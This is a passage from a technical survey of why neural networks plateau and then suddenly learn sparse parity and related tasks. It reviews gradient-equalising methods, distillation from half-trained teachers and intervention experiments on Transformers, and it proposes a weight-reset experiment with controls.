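Barak and colleagues used three-layer squaring networks to argue that the drop depends on a signal in the gradient. The argument is strong, but the evidence that layer-by-layer training fails is a calculation. Their failed runs don't add to that evidence, because those networks could not represent the parity and would have failed with any training method.

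The effect also depends on the activation. The first layer of a ReLU network can receive a useful gradient without help from later layers. Barak and colleagues, in their convergence theorem, and Cornacchia and Mossel, in their curriculum proofs, both train the first layer before the second.

### Equalising the directions of the gradient

*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* changes the gradient without changing the data. The first layer's gradient is a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per input bit. A standard decomposition splits this matrix into directions, each with its own strength. If one direction has strength 10 and another has strength 0.1, ordinary SGD moves the weights 100 times as far along the first. The new method sets every nonzero strength to 1, so training proceeds at the same speed in all of those directions.

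The motivation comes from a simple classification problem with one strong and one weak feature. When the initial weight on the weak feature is large, ordinary gradient descent plateaus for a time proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the variance of that feature. Equalising the directions makes the convergence speed independent of ε.

The parity experiments used two-layer ReLU networks with the hinge loss, weight decay and batches of 32. The networks trained on a fixed dataset, so the plateaus came after they had fitted their training examples. A simpler variant, *column normalisation*, divides each column of the gradient by its length. The table shows how many epochs the networks needed to reach 95% test accuracy.

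| Task | Width | Ordinary SGD | Equalised directions | Column normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 2) | 50 | 7,873 | 109 | 520 |
| (100, 3) | 100 | 1,784 | 115 | 120 |
| (50, 4) | 100 | 5,273 | 254 | Did not reach 95% |

The speed-up in epochs ranges from about 15 to 72 times. Each epoch takes longer, so the speed-up in running time is smaller, between 2.5 and 14.5 times.

The exact size of the speed-up is uncertain because a faster, approximate version of the method, which keeps only a chosen number of the strongest directions, gave inconsistent results. Each example contributes at most one direction to the gradient, so a batch of 32 has at most 32 directions. Keeping 40 should therefore discard nothing and give the same results as the exact method. Instead, it took 42 epochs rather than 109 for k = 2 and 180 rather than 115 for k = 3, and it never reached 95% for k = 4. Numerical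 details or chance differences between runs must explain these discrepancies.

It is also unclear why the method works on parities. It strengthens the weak directions, but it also makes the size of each update independent of the gradient's size, which can act like a much higher learning rate when the gradient is small. An experimenter could separate the two effects by scaling the ordinary gradient up to the same total size without equalising its directions.

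Column normalisation raises a problem for a simple version of the Fourier gap explanation. Each column corresponds to one input bit, so normalisation makes the total update at each step the same size for relevant and irrelevant bits, although individual neurons can still receive larger updates at relevant positions. The networks nevertheless learned quickly for k = 2 and k = 3. Perhaps the updates for relevant bits point in the same direction from step to step and add up, while those for irrelevant bits partly cancel. That would be consistent with the sign-based algorithm of Kou and colleagues, which also discards the size of the gradient once it passes a threshold.

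The paper records the distance of the weights from initialisation on the parity task. With equalised directions, the network learned faster, and the distance jumped at the start, then settled at about the same level as with ordinary SGD. The jump doesn't show that the network was making progress on the parity, because updates of a fixed size would move the weights a long way early on whatever the labels were. The experiments did not track the Fourier gap or the relevant weights.

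### Changing how neurons behave

Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, added seven mechanisms to a network and switched them on and off in different combinations. The task was a (40, 3) parity with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 hidden neurons, close to the setup of Merrill and colleagues. Each combination had 20 runs, and all combinations used the same random seeds.

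Two mechanisms produced most of the benefit. *Homeostasis* slowly raises a neuron's activation threshold if the neuron is active on more than 12% of examples, and lowers it if the neuron is active on fewer. *Structural plasticity* uses only the largest 35% of the first-layer weights and updates this selection every ten epochs.

| Mechanisms switched on | Epoch of perfect test accuracy |
|---|---|
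| None | 137 |
| Homeostasis | 69 |
| Structural plasticity | 43 |
| Homeostasis and structural plasticity | 22 |
| All seven | 18 |

With no mechanisms, runs reached perfect test accuracy an average of 67 epochs after perfect training accuracy. With all seven, the gap was only two epochs, so the period of memorisation almost disappeared. These averages include only the runs that reached perfect test accuracy, so a combination with many failures could look faster than it was.

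The effect of homeostasis fits the theory of the Fourier gap well. For k = 3, a ReLU neuron needs a suitable bias to receive any signal, and with 40 equal weights the best bias makes it active on about 13% of uniform inputs, close to Leon's target of 12%. Homeostasis may therefore have widened the Fourier gap by moving the neurons' thresholds close to the best value. Measuring the gap with and without homeostasis would test this.

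Structural plasticity might instead help by amplifying progress that has already begun. If the relevant weights are already slightly larger than most others, discarding the small weights removes noise from irrelevant bits and keeps the relevant weights.

Neither explanation has direct support yet. Leon measured the structure of the trained networks, such as how many neurons were active, but not how that structure developed during the plateau. The mechanisms also change which neurons respond, how strongly they respond and how quickly the network fits its training set, so an earlier drop could have several causes.

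### Learning from a half-trained teacher

The closest existing test is in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether a partly trained network contains information that another network can use. In *knowledge distillation*, a small network (the student) trains on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher) instead of the true labels. The teacher has usually finished training, but in *progressive distillation* the student learns from copies of the teacher saved at several points during the teacher's training.

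The task was a (100, 6) parity, which has about 1.2 billion possible supports. Both networks had two layers, but the teacher had 50,000 hidden neurons and the student had 100. The teacher trained for 20 million steps. Every step used one fresh example. The teacher's accuracy stayed near chance for more than nine million steps and then rose over the next million or so.

Panigrahi and colleagues saved copies of the teacher at the beginning, middle and end of this rise. They trained a separate student on each copy for a million steps, then switched each student to the finished teacher.

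| Teacher's training steps | Stage of the drop | Did the student reach 100%? |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | Beginning | No |
| 10.2 million | Middle | Yes |
| 10.8 million | End | No |

Students with 1,000 neurons gave similar results. The teacher's accuracy cannot explain these results, because the copy from the end of the drop was more accurate than the one from the middle but less useful.

The middle copy of the teacher answered in a different pattern from the others. Panigrahi and colleagues measured how strongly the teacher's output correlated with each input bit. During the drop, the correlations were much stronger for the six relevant bits than for the rest, and they faded as training continued.

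All of this correlation must come from the teacher's mistakes, because the true label has no correlation with any single bit. Suppose, for example, that a half-trained teacher for a three-bit parity answers +1 only when all three relevant bits are +1. It is right on five of the eight settings, or 62.5% of the time, and its answers have a correlation of 0.25 with each relevant bit and zero with every irrelevant bit. A student can therefore find the relevant bits one at a time, which is impossible with the correct labels.

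A nearly perfect teacher makes too few mistakes to help in this way. If its error rate is e, the correlation between its answers and any one bit can't exceed 2e, which is 0.02 at an error rate of 1%. This explains why the copy from the end of the drop was less useful than the one from the middle.

The teacher's answers can give the student a much larger gradient than the true labels do. For a typical ReLU neuron with about 100 inputs and random signs as weights, the true labels of a six-bit parity give a population gradient of about 0.000012 at a relevant position. If the teacher's answers have a correlation of 0.1 with each relevant bit, the gradient there is about 0.05, or about 4,000 times as large.

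A teacher's output can also show how confident it is in each answer, which might help the student for other reasons. To rule this out, Panigrahi and colleagues made the teacher's answers almost completely certain. The teacher gives each of the two possible labels a score, and a formula divides the scores by a number called the temperature and turns the results into probabilities. They set the temperature to 0.0001, so a difference of only 0.001 between the scores becomes a difference of 10, which gives the preferred label a probability of 99.995%. Such outputs are nearly *one-hot*, meaning one label has a probability of almost 1 and the other almost 0. The student learned which answer the teacher preferred, but almost nothing about its confidence.

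Panigrahi and colleagues also prove, for two-layer ReLU networks trained one layer at a time, that an intermediate teacher can reduce the number of examples a student needs. After the first stage, the teacher's output has a correlation of at least order $1/k$ with every relevant bit and a much smaller correlation with every irrelevant bit. The student's gradient is similarly larger for relevant bits, so about $k^2$ examples, times a logarithmic factor, are enough for the weights on those bits to stand out.

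To reach a loss of ε, the student then needs about

$$2^k n^2 \epsilon^{-2} + k^3$$

examples in total, up to logarithmic factors. A student that learns only from the finished teacher needs about $n^{k-1}$, unless it can detect the slight correlations left by the teacher's remaining errors, which takes about $1/\epsilon^2$. For n = 100 and k = 6, $n^{k-1}$ is ten billion, whereas $2^k n^2$ is 640,000. These figures leave out constants and the factor of $\epsilon^{-2}$, so they illustrate the difference in scaling but don't predict actual training times.

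The experiment changes the student's labels but not the teacher's training, so it shows that a student can use information from the middle of the teacher's drop, but it doesn't show that this information causes the drop. Panigrahi and colleagues measured the correlations but did not control them, and the three copies also differed in other ways, including their accuracy and the more complicated patterns in their answers. In a further example, they found that correlations with products of a few relevant bits can also help a student.

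A sharper test would use artificial labels with the same error rate as the middle copy. In one version the errors would be random, and in the other they would reproduce the middle copy's correlations with the relevant bits. If only the second version helped, those correlations would explain the student's success.

All three copies of the teacher come from during the drop, so the experiment doesn't show whether the teacher had usable information in the nine million steps before it. The earliest copy is the closest to that period, and its student did not reach 100%. In principle, a million examples are enough to detect a correlation of about 0.003. The earliest teacher's correlations may have been weaker than that, or the student may have used them inefficiently.

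The theorem suggests that a teacher could help even on the plateau. In the proof, the useful part of the intermediate teacher's output consists of single bits, and the rest consists of products of odd numbers of bits. When k is even, such a function has no correlation with the parity, and its sign is right exactly half the time. The teacher would therefore be at chance accuracy while its outputs already indicated which bits are in the support. But the proof uses large batches, and its teacher reaches this state without a long plateau. Panigrahi and colleagues use one example per step in their experiments, and they leave this gap between the proof and the experiments for future work.

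Students could also train on copies of the teacher from two, five and eight million steps. Success would be strong evidence of usable information on the plateau, but failure would be harder to interpret, because a student learns only from the teacher's answers, and progress in the weights need not change those answers in a way that helps. The disjoint-PolyNet is an extreme case, because its output multiplies one sum from each block and so never correlates with any single bit. A student could not use such correlations to find the relevant bits, however far the teacher's relevant weights had grown.

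## What have interventions on other plateaus shown, and how would the same test work for parity?

Several researchers have changed a hidden quantity during a plateau on tasks other than parity and observed how this affected the drop in loss. Their results can't establish what causes the drop on parity, but they show which comparisons a parity experiment would need and which can mislead.

### Giving a Transformer the right attention

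The clearest example comes from *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, in which Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a small Transformer with one attention head to read 16 numbers, copy the first, and then output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Every training step used fresh examples, as in the online parity experiments. The network soon learned to copy the first number, but it got most of the other outputs wrong until its loss suddenly dropped.

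To compute a sum, the head has to attend to the right two inputs. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of its attention that went to those inputs. The share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 during training, and it had already grown noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

They then copied the attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent the inputs) from a finished network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from random starting weights. The plateau disappeared. It remained when they froze the feed-forward layer or only the embeddings, so removing the plateau depended on which part of the solution the network was given.

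A second experiment is more informative because it left the network to find the attention pattern itself, instead of supplying part of the finished solution. Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the right inputs by a constant from a chosen step onwards. Multiplying it by 10 shortened the plateau, whether they began at the start of training or at step 25, 50 or 75. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau much longer. General disruption would explain a longer plateau but not a shorter one, so the effect in both directions is good evidence that attention controls the timing. However, because the multiplier stayed in place, it changed how the network worked for the rest of training, not only its state at one moment. Multiplying the attention on the same number of wrong inputs would be a useful control.

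### A control that fails at full strength

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, changed the gradient instead. Xu trained two-layer Transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, and they grokked after roughly 2,000 to 3,400 steps. Xu recorded how the attention weights moved during training and found 16 directions that captured much of this movement. From step 500, after the networks had memorised their training set, Xu kept the part of the gradient along these directions and multiplied the rest by 1 − s, where s is the strength of the intervention.

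The paper sometimes describes this as suppressing the learned directions, but the formula does the opposite. It confines training to them.

| Strength s | Learned directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Grokking 600–800 steps later | Less than 50 steps' difference |
| 1 | No grokking in 12 runs | No grokking |

At full strength, the random directions also prevented grokking, so the full-strength result is no evidence that the learned directions are special. The network has about 290,000 parameters, and training can hardly continue when the gradient can act in only 16 directions. The learned directions also involve only the attention weights, so at full strength the gradient no longer updates any other part of the network.

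The partial-strength comparison looks more convincing, but its control may be too weak. A random set of 16 directions contains only about 0.006% of the squared length of a typical gradient, so the random version shrinks almost the whole gradient by the same factor. Xu's optimiser, AdamW, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. This largely cancels a uniform shrinkage, so the random intervention barely changes training. A fairer control would use other directions that contain as much of the gradient as the learned ones.

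In the same study, Xu measured how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order, which reflects the curvature of the loss surface. At the main learning rate, this measure began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking in all 12 runs that grokked. But when Xu boosted it by repeatedly pushing the weights in the directions it picks out, all 27 runs grokked at about the usual time.

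Xu's follow-up, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), reports that the same kind of push sped up grokking on two other tasks, by about 32% when a network translated commands into sequences of actions and by about 50% when one tracked the nesting depth of brackets. A measure's causal role can evidently differ between tasks, so results from arithmetic or brackets can't replace a test on parity.

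### A structured but wrong control

A good control for adding the right structure is to add equally orderly structure that is wrong for the task. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) used this control with Transformers learning addition modulo 97. An extra loss term pulled together the network's internal representations of examples in the same group and pushed apart those of examples in different groups. Only the grouping varied between conditions.

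The true grouping put examples with the same a + b together. The wrong one used a − b, which is just as regular but is wrong for addition. A third grouping was random, so the network could satisfy it only by memorisation. Howe's companion study, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), added a grouping by size, which put a and b into bands of ten.

| Grouping | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
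|---|---|
| No extra term | 10 of 10 |
| Same a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Same a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Same size bands | 1 of 15 |
| Random | 0 of 20 |

The size bands are learnable, yet they blocked generalisation almost completely, so a structure being learnable is not enough to allow it. Howe's explanation is that a + b and a − b both use the same wave-like representations of the two numbers, combined in different ways, while the size bands need a different kind.

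The evidence that the right structure speeds up learning is weaker than the first paper's title suggests. Runs with the true grouping generalised less reliably than runs with no extra term. At the strongest of three settings, the median run took 20% less time than its matched baseline, but at the two weaker settings it took about 20% more. Some runs were much faster, including one that generalised after 2,000 epochs instead of 5,500.

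The extra term also doubled or tripled the total weight norm. Howe imposed the same rise in norm on 15 networks without the term, and none generalised, so the larger norm can't explain the successes. Holding the norm at a low value while keeping the true grouping made training a median of 8.6 times as fast as the baseline. The companion study then found that ordinary training was equally fast at the best fixed norm, so the speed there came from controlling the norm, not from the grouping. The grouping did keep training fast over a much wider range of norms.

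Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, also controlled for the norm. Before their Transformers grokked, activity in the last hidden layer concentrated in fewer directions. When they prevented this by mixing the representations, grokking came about 5,000 steps later. The delay grew to about 8,300 steps when they also kept the weight norm on its usual path, so the norm probably doesn't explain it. But mixing representations could also delay grokking by hindering learning in some other way, as many kinds of damage would. A change that makes the drop come sooner is harder to attribute to damage.

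Howe also found that applying the true grouping for only the first 2,000 epochs gave a median speed-up of 2.7 times, compared with 1.25 times when it stayed on throughout. A temporary change early in training can therefore have a lasting effect on timing, which matters for the design of a parity experiment. Howe tried a small sparse parity too, but the networks generalised immediately, so there was no delay to study.

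### Keeping the loss flat while features improve

Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, switched the loss between flat and falling while the hidden progress continued. The task was regression, not parity. The inputs were random continuous numbers, and the targets came from a small ReLU network that responded to only a few input directions. Kumar trained deeper networks on this task and measured how well the input directions these networks relied on matched the relevant ones.

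The first layer trained throughout. While the later layers were frozen, the average loss stayed nearly flat but the alignment kept improving. Unfreezing the later layers at step 500 made the loss start to fall, and freezing them at step 500 in other runs made it level off. The alignment rose in both cases, as long as the later layers trained slowly when active. Across networks of 4 to 24 layers, the weakest match between the two sets of directions rose by 0.38 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the later layers were frozen.

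These plateaus differ from those on parity in two ways. First, unfreezing lowered the loss by only 8% to 14% in the eight-layer networks, whereas on parity, accuracy rises from chance to near-perfect. Second, the plateau depended on an unusual optimiser whose steps don't shrink with the gradient, so the loss bounced between two values. When gradient descent or Adam trained the first layer, the loss fell.

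Even so, the experiment raises the possibility that good features in the first layer may not lower the loss until later layers learn to use them. A parity test therefore has to cover the possibility that the relevant weights in a two-layer network are ready well before the loss drops, and that the second layer determines when it drops.

### Removing a feature from a finished network

A more common causal test is run after training ends. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained Transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and searching a graph. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to look for intermediate results inside the network, such as the carry bit in addition, and detected several of them before the loss fell.

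They then erased individual features from trained networks by shifting the internal activity until the probe could no longer read the feature. As a control, they removed random directions. Erasing the carry bit reduced accuracy by 41 percentage points more than removing a random direction did on 16-bit addition, and by 75 points more on 64-bit addition. Erasing a bit of the first number being added had erratic effects. It had no effect for 16-bit numbers, but reduced accuracy by 93 points for 32-bit numbers and by 6 points for 64-bit numbers.

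Naidu and colleagues conclude that the features are causally related to the eventual drop in loss, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that the finished network uses most of them. On parity, setting the relevant weights of a finished network to zero would reduce its accuracy to 50%, even if those weights had stayed at their starting values until ten steps before the drop.

The test can also miss a real cause. In Panigrahi and colleagues' distillation experiments, the half-trained teacher's answers correlated with single relevant bits, but these correlations later faded. Removing them from the finished teacher would change almost nothing, even if they had contributed to learning earlier.

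### A proposed experiment on the (50, 3) parity

The experiment proposed here takes its method of comparing runs from Lin and Wang, who studied a (50, 3) parity with a fixed set of 550 training examples. At many points on the plateau, they saved the complete training state, including the weights, the optimiser's memory and the state of the random number generator. They started ten copies of the run from each saved state, changed the weight decay of each copy by a different amount for 500 epochs, and then restored it. They recorded how much earlier or later each copy generalised than the original run.

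Changing weight decay early in the plateau shifted the timing of generalisation in no clear pattern. Later, but still before test accuracy rose, increasing it made generalisation happen earlier and decreasing it delayed generalisation, with larger changes having larger effects. This pattern may be less clear in ordinary runs, because Lin and Wang analysed only 24 of 508 networks, chosen for their long plateaus and clean rises in accuracy. Weight decay also acts on every weight, so the experiment can't identify which weights mattered. Sivasankar's withdrawn causal claim about synchronisation had a similar weakness.

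A parity version could avoid this by changing selected weights directly. The experimenter would train small two-layer networks online, using plain SGD with a constant learning rate. The weights are then the entire training state, and every copy can receive the same future batches. One untouched copy would train until the drop. The experimenter would then return to the halfway point and make four other copies, each with one change:

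- Return the three relevant weights of every neuron to their starting values, and let them train again.
- Return three irrelevant weights per neuron to their starting values. A second version would move them as far as the first change moved the relevant weights.
- Replace the relevant weights with their values from a slightly later checkpoint of the untouched copy, while accuracy is still at chance.
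- Add random noise to the irrelevant weights until the weight movement is larger than it was at that later checkpoint.

An experimenter who takes the later values from the same run doesn't have to decide which way each weight should move. In some neurons, a relevant weight may need to shrink and change sign before it can help.

Suppose the untouched copy drops at step 20,000, the changed copies start from step 10,000, and the later checkpoint is from step 12,000. The table shows when the drop would occur under each of four hypotheses.

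| What sets the timing? | Relevant weights reset | Irrelevant weights changed | Relevant weights advanced | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the relevant weights | 30,000 | About 20,000 | 18,000 | After 20,000 |
| Something else in the network | About 20,000 | About 20,000 | About 20,000 | About 20,000 |
| Any disturbance causes a delay | After 20,000 | Equally late | After 20,000 | After 20,000 |
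| Distance from the starting weights | After 20,000 | About 20,000 | Before 20,000 | Before 20,000 |

The first row assumes that the relevant weights carry all the progress, so resetting them loses the progress from the first 10,000 steps and advancing them saves 2,000 steps. If the reset moved the drop to step 25,000 instead, about half the progress was probably stored elsewhere. If resetting the weights delayed the drop a lot but advancing them didn't make it come sooner, the relevant weights would be necessary, but something else, perhaps the second layer, would be limiting when the drop happens.

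Theory already rules out the last row for plain SGD, so the noise condition mainly shows that weight movement can increase a lot without making the drop happen sooner.

The formula for a single sine neuron suggests these changes would have very different effects. Suppose the relevant weights have grown from 0.1 to 0.2 by the halfway point, while the irrelevant ones are still at 0.1.

- Resetting the relevant weights reduces the gradient at each of them to about a quarter of its value.
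- Moving three irrelevant weights from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces that gradient by only about 4%.
- Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all 47 irrelevant weights reduces it by about a fifth, but raises the weight movement from 0.1 to about 0.25.

### Controls for the parity experiment

Small changes may shift the drop by chance, as the disordered early results of Lin and Wang suggest. Some copies should therefore receive only a tiny random change, to show how much the timing varies by chance. The experimenter should also repeat each comparison with several sequences of future batches and many initial networks. If the difference between paired copies varies by 1,000 steps from one network to the next, 100 networks would give the average difference to within about 100 steps, so a 2,000-step advance would be easy to detect.

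The advanced copy must still be at chance accuracy immediately after the change. A test on 100,000 strings has a sampling error of about 0.16 percentage points, so it would detect even a small rise.

A structured but wrong control, like Howe's, would move three irrelevant weights in every neuron by the same amounts as the advance moved the relevant ones, preparing the network for a parity of the wrong bits. If the drop still came sooner, larger weights on any bits would be enough to explain the benefit.

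Partial resets would help separate a specific effect from general damage. In the disjoint-PolyNet with k = 3, each relevant weight has doubled from 1 to 2 by the halfway point. Undoing a quarter of that growth raises the time left from 0.5 to 0.57, undoing half raises it to 0.67, and undoing all of it raises it to 1. An ordinary network may not match these numbers, but the delay should grow with the size of the reset, and much more slowly when the weights being reset are irrelevant. Resetting the second layer and the biases separately would show whether they store some of the progress.

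Even with these controls, the main experiment can't separate the effect of the relevant weights from that of the Fourier gap, because advancing the weights also strengthens the gradient. To separate them, the experimenter could advance the relevant weights and then update them with the gradients recorded from the untouched copy. The weights would keep their head start, but it wouldn't strengthen the gradients used to update them.

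If the relevant weights in the disjoint-PolyNet are moved from 2 to 2.5 at the halfway point, they reach 10 at time 0.8 instead of 0.9 with normal training. With the recorded gradients, they stay exactly 0.5 ahead of the untouched weights and reach 10 at about 0.895. Almost all the benefit of the head start in this model therefore comes from the stronger gradients that follow it. A similar result in an ordinary network would be direct evidence that the growing signal causes the drop.
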